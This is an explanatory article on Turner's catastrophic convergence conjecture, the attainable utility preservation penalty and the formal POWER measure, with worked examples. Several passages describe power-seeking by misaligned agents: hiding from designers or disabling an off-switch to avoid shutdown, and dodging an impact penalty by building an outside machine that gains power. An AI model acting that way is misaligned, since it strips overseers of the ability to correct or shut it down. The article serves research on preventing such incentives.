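# Power as attainable utility in the catastrophic convergence conjecture

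## The conjecture and the idea of attainable utility

The catastrophic convergence conjecture is a claim in AI safety research about why an artificial agent with the wrong goal might do people great harm. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, proposed it in February 2020: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." It appears in the ninth of the fifteen essays in *Reframing Impact* (2019), which Turner wrote under his online name, TurnTrout.

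A misaligned goal (Turner's "unaligned") is one whose optimal pursuit is not what people want, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that serves a goal as well as possible. The conjecture is therefore about what a goal rewards, whether or not any existing machine could find the best way of pursuing it. Turner's explanation doesn't involve malice. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips could make more of them if it controlled more metal and if nobody could switch it off, and both would leave people worse off. Turner holds that when the best pursuit of a misaligned goal ends in disaster, this kind of incentive is usually the reason. His wording also suggests a stronger claim, that disaster is the common outcome for misaligned goals.

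Turner uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and "catastrophe" to mean the destruction of agents' ability to get what they want. He measures ability in both definitions with the same quantity, attainable utility (AU), which is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its current situation.

### Side effects

The conjecture grew out of a smaller problem, which is that machines can break things while pursuing their goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers a robotic factory assistant whose designers gave it an objective that covers its job but omits the nearby equipment. Amodei and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that an objective implicitly assigns no value to anything it omits, so an agent will wreck it for even a tiny gain on the task. The designers can correct the objective as soon as they see the damage,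 but the equipment stays broken, which makes every later objective that needs it harder to achieve.

Turner and colleagues picture the writing of objectives as a repeated game. The designers supply an objective, the agent optimises it, and the designers see what went wrong and supply a better one. In the early rounds, the designers want the agent to remain able to do well when the right objective arrives, although nobody can yet write that objective down.

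Listing forbidden effects helps only partly, because designers who forgot to include something in the objective can forget it in the list too. An impact measure is meant to make the list unnecessary. It measures how much an agent's actions change things, without specifying which things, and designers subtract it from the agent's reward. In the opening essay of *Reframing Impact*, Turner aimed for a measure that might stop even a powerful agent with a flawed objective from ruining things, without assuming anything about what the objective is.

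Any measure of change needs a point of comparison, and choosing one has proved awkward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes in a review of the literature that these methods typically penalise departures from a baseline, often the world in which the agent takes no action. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal can collect the reward and then throw the vase away, which returns the world to the baseline. Turner and colleagues instead compare, at each step, acting with doing nothing at that step.

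The stepwise comparison solves the problem with the vase but creates another. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, gave Turner an example from the researcher Victoria Krakovna. A robot opens the door to leave a house, and if the door stays open, wind will blow in and break things. The baseline of doing nothing now includes that breakage, so closing the door counts as a departure from the baseline, which gives the robot a reason to leave it open. Turner replied that he did not yet know how to keep the benefits of the stepwise comparison without this fault.

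The problem persists beyond the small simulated worlds in which researchers first studied it. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents built on language models will spend fuel to avoid killing animals when the task's objectives do not mention the harm.

### Optimal value in a corridor

Turner's formal work uses the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards. A very small Markov decision process is enough to show the model's parts.

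Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors, one to a workshop and one to a storeroom. Each door locks permanently once the robot goes through it. The robot can also wait where it is. The three places are the *states*, and waiting and going through a door are the *actions*. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after each action. In this example, each action has only one possible result. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *reward function* represents a goal by assigning a number to each state (in some versions, to each pair of state and action). For example, a reward of 1 for the workshop and 0 everywhere else represents the goal of being in the workshop.

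The *discount rate*, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how much the future counts. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ to the power *t* of its face value. The *optimal value* of a state *s* under a reward function *R* is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy π can earn from there:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right], \quad s_0 = s.$$

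With γ at 0.9, a robot already in the workshop earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which sums to 10. From the corridor, the same goal is worth 9 because the rewards begin one step later. A policy of waiting one step before going in earns 8.1, and a policy of walking into the storeroom earns nothing. The *Q-value* of an action is what the agent earns by taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. In the corridor, waiting therefore has a Q-value of 8.1 for the workshop goal.

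Turner and his co-authors identify attainable utility with optimal value. There is one such number for each goal in each state, and for three simple goals the corridor world gives these:

| Goal | From the corridor | From the workshop | From the storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the corridor | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Be in the workshop | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Be in the storeroom | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Turner calls the attainable utilities of all kinds of goals, taken together, the AU landscape. When the robot walks into the workshop, one attainable utility rises from 9 to 10 and two others fall to zero, even though almost nothing has changed physically.

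### Impact as a change in ability

Earlier impact measures counted changes in features of the world, or the states that an agent could no longer reach. Turner thinks this is the wrong place to start, and that how big a deal an event is depends on how much it changes somebody's ability to get what they want. Rearranging a cluster of stars that nobody will ever visit would change the state of the world enormously, but it would matter to no one. A person who goes blind suffers a very large loss from a small physical change.

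He asks his readers to imagine the sea covering a forest. Deer's prospects of survival there collapse, while those of fish improve. Even an exact description of the water does not capture this difference unless it includes who is there and what they can do. Similarly, someone standing on the moon without equipment has poor prospects for nearly any goal, including growing food and meeting friends, and we can know this while knowing very little about what the rocks are made of.

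Turner's *Deducing Impact* (2019) gives examples in which impact also depends on a person's situation and expectations. A traffic jam matters a lot to a late commuter and to hardly anyone else. If the sun exploded, it would matter to almost any agent on Earth, whatever its goals, but not to an alien in a distant star system. People who had grown up expecting the explosion would find it momentous to learn that it wasn't going to happen, while people who had always expected the sun to keep shining would not.

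In the discussion of *Attainable Utility Theory*, another essay in the series, a reader suggested that the account was close to a tautology. Turner agreed that it was one, but said it was useful because it drew attention to people's wish that an AI leave them able to get what they want, which earlier writing on impact had hardly acknowledged. The account does exclude some things. Hearing a passenger's address changes all of a taxi driver's plans for the next half hour, but one address is as good as another for the driver's purposes, so on Turner's theory there is no impact. Another reader imagined learning that a planet of aliens, whose joys and sufferings cancelled out exactly, had been destroyed long ago, beyond anyone's influence. The news would change nobody's ability to do anything, but it still felt like a big deal to this reader. Turner answered that it did not feel so to him. Both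 were relying on introspection, and such cases leave the account open to doubt as a theory of what people mean by impact, though it does not depend on them as a proposal about what designers should protect.

The contrast between abilities and world states is also less sharp than it is in the slogan. Turner proved that in finite deterministic decision processes, the AU landscape and the dynamics of the environment contain the same information. In the table above, the 9 in the corridor column for the workshop goal is nine-tenths of 10, so the workshop must be one step away, and the zeros show that nobody can get back out of either room. The values for the three goals are enough to redraw the map, and in general the optimal values for as many reward functions as there are states can be enough. The landscape presents the same facts with more emphasis on what agents can do. Whether that emphasis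 is right depends on which goals go into the table, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

### Beliefs and perfect plans

Turner uses the word "attainable" for two different quantities. In the informal essays, attainable utility (AU) depends on an agent's beliefs. People estimate how well things will go for them, given what they believe about the world and what they expect to do, and they feel an impact when that estimate changes. Turner says explicitly that the estimate need not match what could really happen. In the formal work, AU is optimal value, which is what an agent would get by following a perfect plan, and such an agent knows everything relevant to that plan.

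Optimal value can differ greatly from an agent's own estimate of what it can achieve. Suppose a person is standing in front of a safe full of money but doesn't know the combination. Their optimal value is high because it is the maximum over all policies, including the one that dials the right digits. Their own estimate of their prospects is low, and it is the better guide to what will happen. Or suppose a fire destroys every medical book and every record of how to make drugs. People can still make the hand movements that would produce an antibiotic, so the optimal value of curing infections hardly changes, even though they have lost the ability in any ordinary sense.

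It would be unsafe to make an AI preserve either people's believed prospects or their real ones. In a comment on TurnTrout's *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), John Wentworth imagined people who care about the happiness of ghosts. An AI could protect their believed prospects by deceiving them about ghosts, while protecting their real prospects would require it to preserve something that corresponds to nothing in the world. TurnTrout added the case of a person who is about to drive off a cliff and would realise it after a little more thought. Realising it would lower the person's estimate of their prospects, so an AI told to keep that estimate high would have a reason to distract them. He conceded that the formalisms were not accurate enough to serve as an explicit objective.

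The gap matters little for artificial agents in small simulated worlds, since the experimenter can compute optimal values or let the agent learn them. It matters much more when the agents who might lose their abilities are people, because the theorems about power concern perfect plans, while people also fear losing knowledge, skill and organisation.

### From impact to the conjecture

If impact on people means a change in their ability to get what they want, an AI that has to limit its impact would seem to need a detailed understanding of what people want. One commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* raised this objection and added that a machine with such an understanding might have little need of an impact measure. Turner replied by asking why an agent with a goal of its own would have any incentive to harm people, and whether the incentive would be the same if the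 planet belonged to creatures who cared only about pebbles. If it would, the source of the danger is something other than the details of human values, and designers could perhaps remove it without knowing those details.

An earlier experiment had suggested the same thing. Turner and colleagues built agents that lose reward for changing their own ability to achieve a set of randomly generated auxiliary goals, a method they call attainable utility preservation (AUP). In one of their grid worlds, an agent can reach its target quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or more slowly by walking around it. None of the random goals refers to crates. If the attainable utilities of different goals were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number of random goals to protect the crate, but five were enough. The grids were tiny, and one bad push in such a small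 world can make many goals harder to achieve, but Turner told AXRP that a single uninformative goal was enough in later, larger test environments. He also said that he had no formal explanation of why this worked when he wrote the first paper, and that he began his mathematical work on power to find one.

According to the conjecture, many goals give an AI an incentive to gain power because power helps achieve them. Turner first phrased the idea in terms of "outer alignment", meaning whether the objective that designers write down would have good results if a system optimised it fully. He soon called this a mistake and revised the text. The conjecture now concerns what he calls impact alignment, meaning whether an AI's actual conduct is good for people, whatever the system is trying to do.

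At the end of the series, Turner published his confidence in several claims. He gave the conjecture 70%. He gave 85% to the claim that, if the conjecture is true, AUP as a concept (an agent pursues its task and is penalized for changing its power, whatever the exact formula) prevents catastrophe. Together these imply about 60% confidence that the conjecture is true and AUP as a concept prevents catastrophe. He gave 95% to the claim that attainable utility describes how people feel impact, and 65% to the claim that some version of AUP would solve side effects in a very wide class of real tasks for agents less capable than humans. In a note to the 70% figure, he mentioned that Krakovna had intuitions against neatly separating goals that reward catastrophe directly from goals that reward it by way of power.

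Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), later extended the theorems on power-seeking from optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures. But by the time of the AXRP interview, he was less excited about impact measures as a protection against very capable systems. He expected competing firms to keep raising the limit on an AI's impact, even if they could set that limit perfectly. He has since added a warning to the conjecture that it treats reward functions as specifications of goals. He now considers this a misconception about trained systems, because reward during training shapes a system's behavior without necessarily becoming its goal.

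## Power as an average over many goals

Turner's measure of power grew out of the penalty term in AUP, the method that protected the crate in the grid world. The penalty measures how much an action changes an agent's abilities by adding up the changes across goals unrelated to the agent's task. While trying to explain why this worked, Turner moved from changes in ability to the level of ability, and he defined power as the average of what an agent could achieve over a distribution of goals.

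### The AUP penalty

The designers give the agent a reward function *R* for its task and a finite set of auxiliary reward functions, *R*₁ to *R*ₙ. They also pick out one action, ∅, as doing nothing. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

Each term compares the best the agent could do for one auxiliary goal after taking the action with the best it could do after a step of inaction. The size of these numbers is arbitrary, since doubling every reward doubles the Q-values without changing which policy is best. Turner and colleagues therefore usually divide the penalty by the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing. They multiply the result by a parameter λ, which loosely expresses how far the designers suspect that the task reward is wrong, and subtract it from the task reward:

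$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The robot in the corridor with two one-way doors can serve as an example. Let waiting count as doing nothing, keep γ at 0.9, and use the three simple goals as the auxiliary set. Entering the workshop then has these effects:

| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of waiting | Q-value of entering the workshop | Absolute change |
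|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the corridor | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Be in the workshop | 8.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Be in the storeroom | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |

The 1 in the first row is the reward the robot collects for the corridor before it leaves. The changes add up to 18, and dividing by 26.2, the total for waiting, gives about 0.69. If the reward for entering the workshop is 1 and λ is 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the robot's net reward for entering is about 0.54, so it goes in. With λ at 1.5, the net reward would be slightly below zero, so it would wait.

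The penalty in the second row is for a gain. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch an agent off, and it could hide from them. Hiding would improve its prospects for almost every auxiliary goal, compared with being off, so a rule that penalised only losses would not discourage it from hiding.

Even with gains included, the comparison can understate what an agent has done. In another of their examples, an agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two time steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With γ at 0.9, their formulas give disabling the switch at once a value of 10 and doing nothing a value of 9. Doing nothing gets a 9 because an agent that pursued the auxiliary goal perfectly would still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore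 only 1, although a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 10. To correct this, they use a model of the environment to compare "disable the switch, then do nothing for several steps" with doing nothing throughout.

Before AUP, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had proposed an impact measure that combines many abilities. Their 2018 method, *relative reachability*, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) express both methods as a weighted sum over goals of some function of the change in optimal value. Relative reachability has one goal for each state of the world, which is to reach that state. The function counts losses and ignores gains, and every goal has the same weight, so the result is an average over states. AUP replaces those goals with any reward functions the designers choose, including random ones, and uses the absolute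 value as the function.

### Why the agent's abilities and not the human's

When a robot breaks a vase, the vase's owner bears the loss, but AUP measures what the robot can no longer do. Daniel Filan raised this on AXRP and wondered whether designers use the robot's abilities simply because they already know its possible actions. Turner said that this was a big part of it. A Q-value for a person would require a list of everything the person could do at each moment and the consequences, and he did not know how to overcome the difficulties in writing one.

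He also argued for treating the robot's abilities as a stand-in for people's own. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do whatever turns out to be right, then people can get what they want through the robot, which limits how far their own prospects can fall. Turner accepted that AUP presupposes the first condition, since an agent that people can't correct would go on doing some modest version of the wrong thing indefinitely. The argument also requires the robot's success to be worth something to its owner. Turner's example of a mismatch was a robot that can drink more coffee per minute than a person can.

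Naiff and Goel call such measures *indexical*, because they refer to what one particular agent can attain. They describe how an agent can therefore avoid a penalty for becoming more able by building a second machine, outside its own control, that gains power instead. The same method does not avoid a penalty for becoming less able.

The penalty also requires that doing nothing be possible and reasonably harmless. On AXRP, Turner described a world shaped like a branching tree, where the agent moves forward at every step and closes off some branches, so nothing it does counts as inaction. He thought a good default would keep the agent able to pursue goals people might give it later. For small worlds where the main danger is breakage, he suggested using whatever policy maximises the agent's power over a uniform distribution of goals. Filan pointed out that in the real world this would mean piling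 up resources, which doesn't sound much like inaction, and Turner agreed that it would be the wrong default there.

### From average optimal value to POWER

To measure how much an agent can do from a given state, one can drop the comparison between actions and average the attainable utilities themselves. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, begin with a goal distribution 𝒟, a set of reward functions with a probability for each. The *average optimal value* of a state *s* is

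$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right].$$

Average optimal value is calculated by finding the value of the best policy for each reward function, then averaging those values. This describes a robot that learns its goal before choosing between two doors, so having a choice raises the average. A robot that had to choose before learning its goal would get little benefit from the second door.

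Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. First, it includes *R*(*s*), the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent collects whatever it does. If the goals in 𝒟 happen to put high rewards on a doorstep that the agent has to leave at once, the doorstep has a high average optimal value, even though standing there gives the agent no extra control. Second, the total grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9 and to 100 when γ is 0.99, and the total usually has no finite value if the agent cares about the distant future as much as the present.

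Turner and colleagues correct both faults in the measure that they write in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only rewards from the next step onwards. Their discount weights are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides by that sum, which turns the total into a weighted average of reward per step. If every state gave a reward of 0.4 under every goal, POWER would be 0.4 everywhere, however patient the agent is.

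In the corridor, with equal weight on the three simple goals and γ at 0.9, the optimal values are 10, 9 and 9. The corridor's own reward is 1 under the first goal and 0 under the others, so subtracting it leaves 9 in all three cases. Multiplying by one-ninth gives 1 each time, so POWER in the corridor is 1. In the workshop, the values after subtraction are 0, 9 and 0, so POWER is one-third. The robot loses two-thirds of its POWER by walking through a door that locks behind it.

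No state could have more POWER than the corridor. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER never exceeds the average, over the goals in 𝒟, of the highest reward in any state. A state attains this maximum if the agent can get from it to any state in one step and can stay wherever it goes. They also prove that if the agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so a patient agent's POWER changes little when it takes a step that it can undo in one step.

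They define one action as seeking more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. Entering the workshop seeks less POWER than waiting in the corridor and exactly as much as entering the storeroom.

### Three places and a random goal

The goals in the corridor were simple enough for mental arithmetic, but each rewarded only a single room. Turner and colleagues' main example uses more varied goals. They draw a separate reward for each state at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, and compare three kinds of place, which can be pictured as a cell, a poolside and a kitchen. The agent can never leave the cell. At the poolside, it can stay or dive into the pool, but it has to come up again after one step. From the kitchen, it can move to a bedroom and back, and it can stay in either room indefinitely.

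In the cell, the agent receives the same random reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so POWER in the cell is 1/2.

Starting in the kitchen, the agent settles in whichever room has the higher reward under its goal. The chance that both rewards lie below some number *x* is *x*², so the larger of the two averages 2/3. POWER in the kitchen is therefore 2/3, whatever the discount rate.

The poolside takes slightly more work. If the poolside pays more than the pool, the agent stays dry. If the pool pays more, the agent dives at every other step. Either way, it receives the larger of the two rewards at the first, third and fifth steps, and so on, and the poolside's own reward at the steps in between. These average 2/3 and 1/2. The steps in between count for γ times as much as the steps before them, because each comes one step later, so

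$$\text{POWER}(\text{poolside},\gamma) = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}}{1+\gamma}.$$

This is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, and the poolside is as good as the kitchen. As γ approaches 1, POWER at the poolside falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58, because a patient agent cares more about having to come up for air.

The cell scores 1/2 rather than 0, even though its occupant has no choices, because some goals happen to favour being in the cell. A POWER value is therefore a poor measure of control unless it is compared with another value for the same goal distribution. Adding options also soon makes little difference to POWER. An agent that can settle in any of *n* places one step away has a POWER of *n*/(*n* + 1) under uniform rewards, which is 0.990 for a hundred places and 0.995 for two hundred. These figures all depend on the goal distribution,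 and a distribution that rewarded only the cell would give the cell the highest POWER of the three.

### Rival measures of power

Turner and colleagues take their informal definition from what philosophers call the *dispositional* view of power, citing Faridun Sattarov's *Power and Technology* (2019). On this view, power is an ability, which people have whether or not they use it. Money is power in this sense because it helps with most things, and someone in handcuffs has little power because they hinder most things. Turner also points out that the French *pouvoir* is both the noun "power" and the verb "to be able to". In his talk *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*, he contrasts this approach with earlier attempts to define power by whether an agent's actions are necessary or sufficient for a wide range of outcomes.

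POWER turns the dispositional view into a number, but loses information about how success is spread among goals. Suppose there are two equally weighted goals, being in the workshop and being in the storeroom. One robot is about to be shut in the workshop, so it will achieve the first goal completely and fail at the second. Another robot will go to one room or the other on a coin toss, so it has an even chance at either goal. Both robots have a POWER of 1/2, even though the second has some prospect of achieving a wider range of goals.

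*Empowerment*, an older measure from information theory, does not use goals. It is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes *n* steps later, or roughly how much its choice of actions could determine what it will observe. Turner and colleagues quote Salge, Glackin and Polani, who say that in a deterministic world with discrete states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In such a world, it is close to the simplest measure of all, counting reachable states.

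The pool separates POWER from the others. The poolside and the kitchen each give access to two states, counting the one where the agent already is, and in both cases the other state is one step away. With γ at 0.5, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Cell | Poolside | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reachable states | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reachable states, discounted by distance | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
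| Empowerment, for any *n* | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| POWER with uniform rewards | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The second row uses the same notion of reachability as Krakovna and colleagues' method. All four measures rank the cell last, but only POWER distinguishes the poolside from the kitchen, because the other three depend on whether the agent can reach a place, while POWER also depends on how long it can stay there.

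Turner and colleagues have two complaints about empowerment. It depends on a chosen horizon *n*, and they give an example in which it changes with whether *n* is odd or even, so it has no long-run value. It also ignores the route an agent takes to the states it can reach. In a simplified version of their example, an agent moves from a starting point to one of two middle states and then to one of two final states, where it stays. In one world, each middle state leads to its own final state, so the first choice determines the final state. In another, the agent can reach either final state from either middle state. Exactly two states are reachable after any number of steps in both worlds, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But the second world allows the agent to pick the better middle state and the better final state independently. With uniform rewards and γ at 0.5, POWER at the start is about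 0.62 in the first world and 0.67 in the second.

They concede that empowerment could be adjusted to handle such cases, perhaps by measuring the agent's influence over whole sequences of states. In his dissertation, Turner still writes that POWER seems to be the better measure. It better reflects how long an agent can stay somewhere and how free its successive choices are. But using it to measure a person's power requires choosing a discount rate, much as empowerment requires choosing a horizon. It also requires choosing a set of goals, which empowerment does not. POWER's advantage also shrinks for very patient agents. As γ approaches 1, the middle states stop mattering, and POWER approaches 2/3 in both worlds.

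### A safe that nobody can open

Every POWER value above assumes that the agent follows the best policy for its goal, however hard that policy is to find. The earlier example of a safe shows how this assumption can raise the values. Suppose the safe has a six-digit code that nobody knows, and its lock allows one attempt. One code in a million opens the safe for good, and any other code jams it for good. Optimal value is calculated as if the owner knew the code, so with uniform random rewards for the two outcomes, the owner's POWER is 2/3, as in the kitchen, and would be the same if the owner did know the code. In practice, the owner has to guess and will almost certainly end up with a jammed safe, whatever the goal. The average reward from guessing is within a millionth of 1/2, the figure for the cell.

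Part of the trouble is that an ordinary Markov decision process has no hidden facts, so an optimal policy can depend on anything in the model, including the code. A model with hidden information would solve the problem for this safe, because the owner's policy could not depend on digits the owner had never seen. But people can also fail to work out a plan when nothing is hidden. If the code were the prime factors of an enormous number painted on the safe's door, the owner would have all the necessary information and still could not open it.

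Turner and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix. They note that some policy has the reader choosing a winning lottery ticket, but that it would be odd to credit the reader with an ability to win lotteries. In his talk, TurnTrout gives the example of a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot you. He argues that your average optimal value is probably still quite high, because some odd series of twitches would incapacitate everyone looking at you, and each optimal policy would begin with those twitches before pursuing its goal. One reader responded "What?", while another thought the claim plausible, given that epilepsy exists.

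In the appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the perfect planner with a function, pol, which takes a goal and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. For γ below 1, the revised measure is

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\right],$$

where *s*′ is the state that comes next when the agent follows the policy, and the average is over goals and over these next states. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

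They illustrate the difference with an agent that has an astronomically large number of actions, which can be thought of as buttons. At the start, half of the buttons lead to a left-hand branch and half to a right-hand branch. On the left, half lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one button leads to a third final state, one other button leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by pressing buttons at random will soon know how to reach three of the five final states, but it has practically no chance of finding the other two. With uniform rewards, and with γ approaching 1, the revised measure gives these values:

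| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it presses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare buttons | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The agent with ordinary knowledge has more power on the left, and the agent with perfect knowledge has more on the right. Which move counts as power-seeking therefore depends on what the agent knows. An agent can also gain power by learning, even if nothing around it changes. The result for the safe's owner is now correct, since their power drops from 2/3 to about 1/2 when they forget the code.

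The drawback of the revision is that power now depends on pol, which somebody has to specify, as well as on the agent's surroundings, discount rate and possible goals. Ordinary POWER doesn't require pol, and it is useful as an upper limit because no policy can earn more than the best one. Overestimating power is the cautious choice when assessing what a very capable machine might do from a certain position, but that doesn't justify using POWER to measure how much ability people have lost.

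In the talk, TurnTrout makes a similar repair by imagining a learning algorithm about as capable as a human, which takes a history of observations and a goal and produces a policy. A person's power in a situation is then the algorithm's average success across many goals, given that person's history. The algorithm would not find the twitches that stop the soldiers, so the person facing them has little power, as common sense suggests. He thinks this approach also explains how people could differ in power in a universe where each of them will take only one course of action, since we can still ask how well the algorithm would have done with other goals.

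Ben Pace said he had no good sense of how to define which solutions a human could find, and Turner's whole account depends on that distinction. Turner suggested restricting the algorithm's history, or making it stop searching after a certain time, but admitted that he had no clean answers yet. Filan asked about systems that do not take a goal as an input, such as a program that has finished training on Atari games and simply plays them. Turner replied that the division into an algorithm and a goal was a conceptual tool. He said it could help explain what people mean by power even if nobody could literally divide a person that way, but anyone implementing it would have to worry about Filan's objection.

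Rob Miles asked how power could ever increase. Someone locked in a box seems to gain power by getting out, but if they can already think of a good escape plan, perhaps they had the power all along. Turner called this the big issue with thinking about power in terms of optimal value. A perfect and very patient planner with a certain way out has practically as much POWER inside the box as outside, because it can already reach everything outside. It can still seek power in the comparative sense, by choosing an action that leaves it with more power than the alternatives would, but it does not expect to end up with more than it has now. People plan imperfectly, so they can be surprised. In Turner's example, someone who believes the box is too hard to escape gains a lot of power when another person lets them out. On the revised measure, they would also gain power by working out how to open the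 box while still inside.

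## Which goals are counted, and with what weight

POWER is an average over goals, so a state's POWER is defined only after someone chooses the goals and their weights. Different choices can change which of two states has more POWER.

Suppose three goals count, and an agent can settle at position A, on the coast, or position B, a few miles inland. The first three rows below give the attainable utility of each goal, and the last two give averages.

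| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Catching fish | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Growing wheat | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Quarrying stone | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Average with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

B has more POWER with equal weights, but A has more if fishing gets a weight of 0.6. The order changes when the weight on fishing passes 3/7, or about 0.43.

Even with equal weights, the averages depend on how one lists the goals. If catching cod and catching herring count as two goals, each with the values in the fishing row, equal weights on the four goals give A 0.55 and B 0.50. The averages also depend on the scale of each goal's rewards, which is arbitrary. With equal weights on the original three goals, doubling every reward for fishing gives A 0.73 and B 0.67.

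The ranking of two positions by POWER is the same under any weights only when one position is at least as good as the other for every goal. If a position C offered 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, A would have more POWER than C under any weights.

In the NeurIPS 2021 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues concede that POWER depends on the goal distribution. If the only goal is to be in a particular terminal state, which the agent can never leave, then that state has the most POWER. Earlier versions of their theorems excluded such cases by assuming that every state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. Turner did not expect realistic tasks to satisfy that assumption, and the 2021 version drops it. Turner and colleagues therefore have to explain in what sense a dead end has less POWER than a place with options, given that some goal distributions rank the dead end higher.

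### Voting by permutation

The answer is to keep the rewards and change which states receive them. In the earlier example, an agent in the cell is stuck with the cell's reward, while an agent in the kitchen can have the better of the kitchen's and the bedroom's. Suppose a goal assigns rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three places. There are six ways to assign them.

| Cell's reward | Kitchen's reward | Bedroom's reward | POWER in the cell | POWER in the kitchen |
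|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The kitchen is ahead in four rows and the cell in two, and no other rewards could have put the cell ahead in more rows than the kitchen. The cell is ahead only when its reward is higher than both of the others, so swapping its reward with the kitchen's puts the kitchen ahead. Each row where the cell is ahead therefore has its own matching row where the kitchen is ahead. The first row matches the third, and the second matches the fourth. The kitchen is also ahead in the last two rows because of the bedroom's reward.

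Turner and colleagues generalise this to whole goal distributions. Applying the same permutation of states to every reward function in a distribution 𝒟 gives a new distribution, and the set of all distributions obtainable in this way is the *orbit* of 𝒟. They say that state *s* has at least as much POWER as state *s*′ for most distributions if, for every 𝒟 with bounded rewards,

$$\#\{\mathcal{D}' : \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s,\gamma) > \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s',\gamma)\} \;\ge\; \#\{\mathcal{D}' : \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s,\gamma) < \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s',\gamma)\},$$

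where 𝒟′ runs over the orbit of 𝒟 and # is the number of members. They prove that this holds if the agent's options at *s* contain a copy of its options at *s*′. An option here is a complete record of how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, and the copy can leave out any option that is never the single best one for some goal. If *s* also has an option of this useful kind that the copy doesn't cover, as the kitchen does, the vote can't be a tie in every orbit.

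"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech, because ties don't count. Suppose the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, which can be assigned in three different ways. The kitchen is better than the cell when the cell gets the 0, and they tie in the other two cases. The kitchen therefore counts as better in "most" cases, although it is better in only a third of them.

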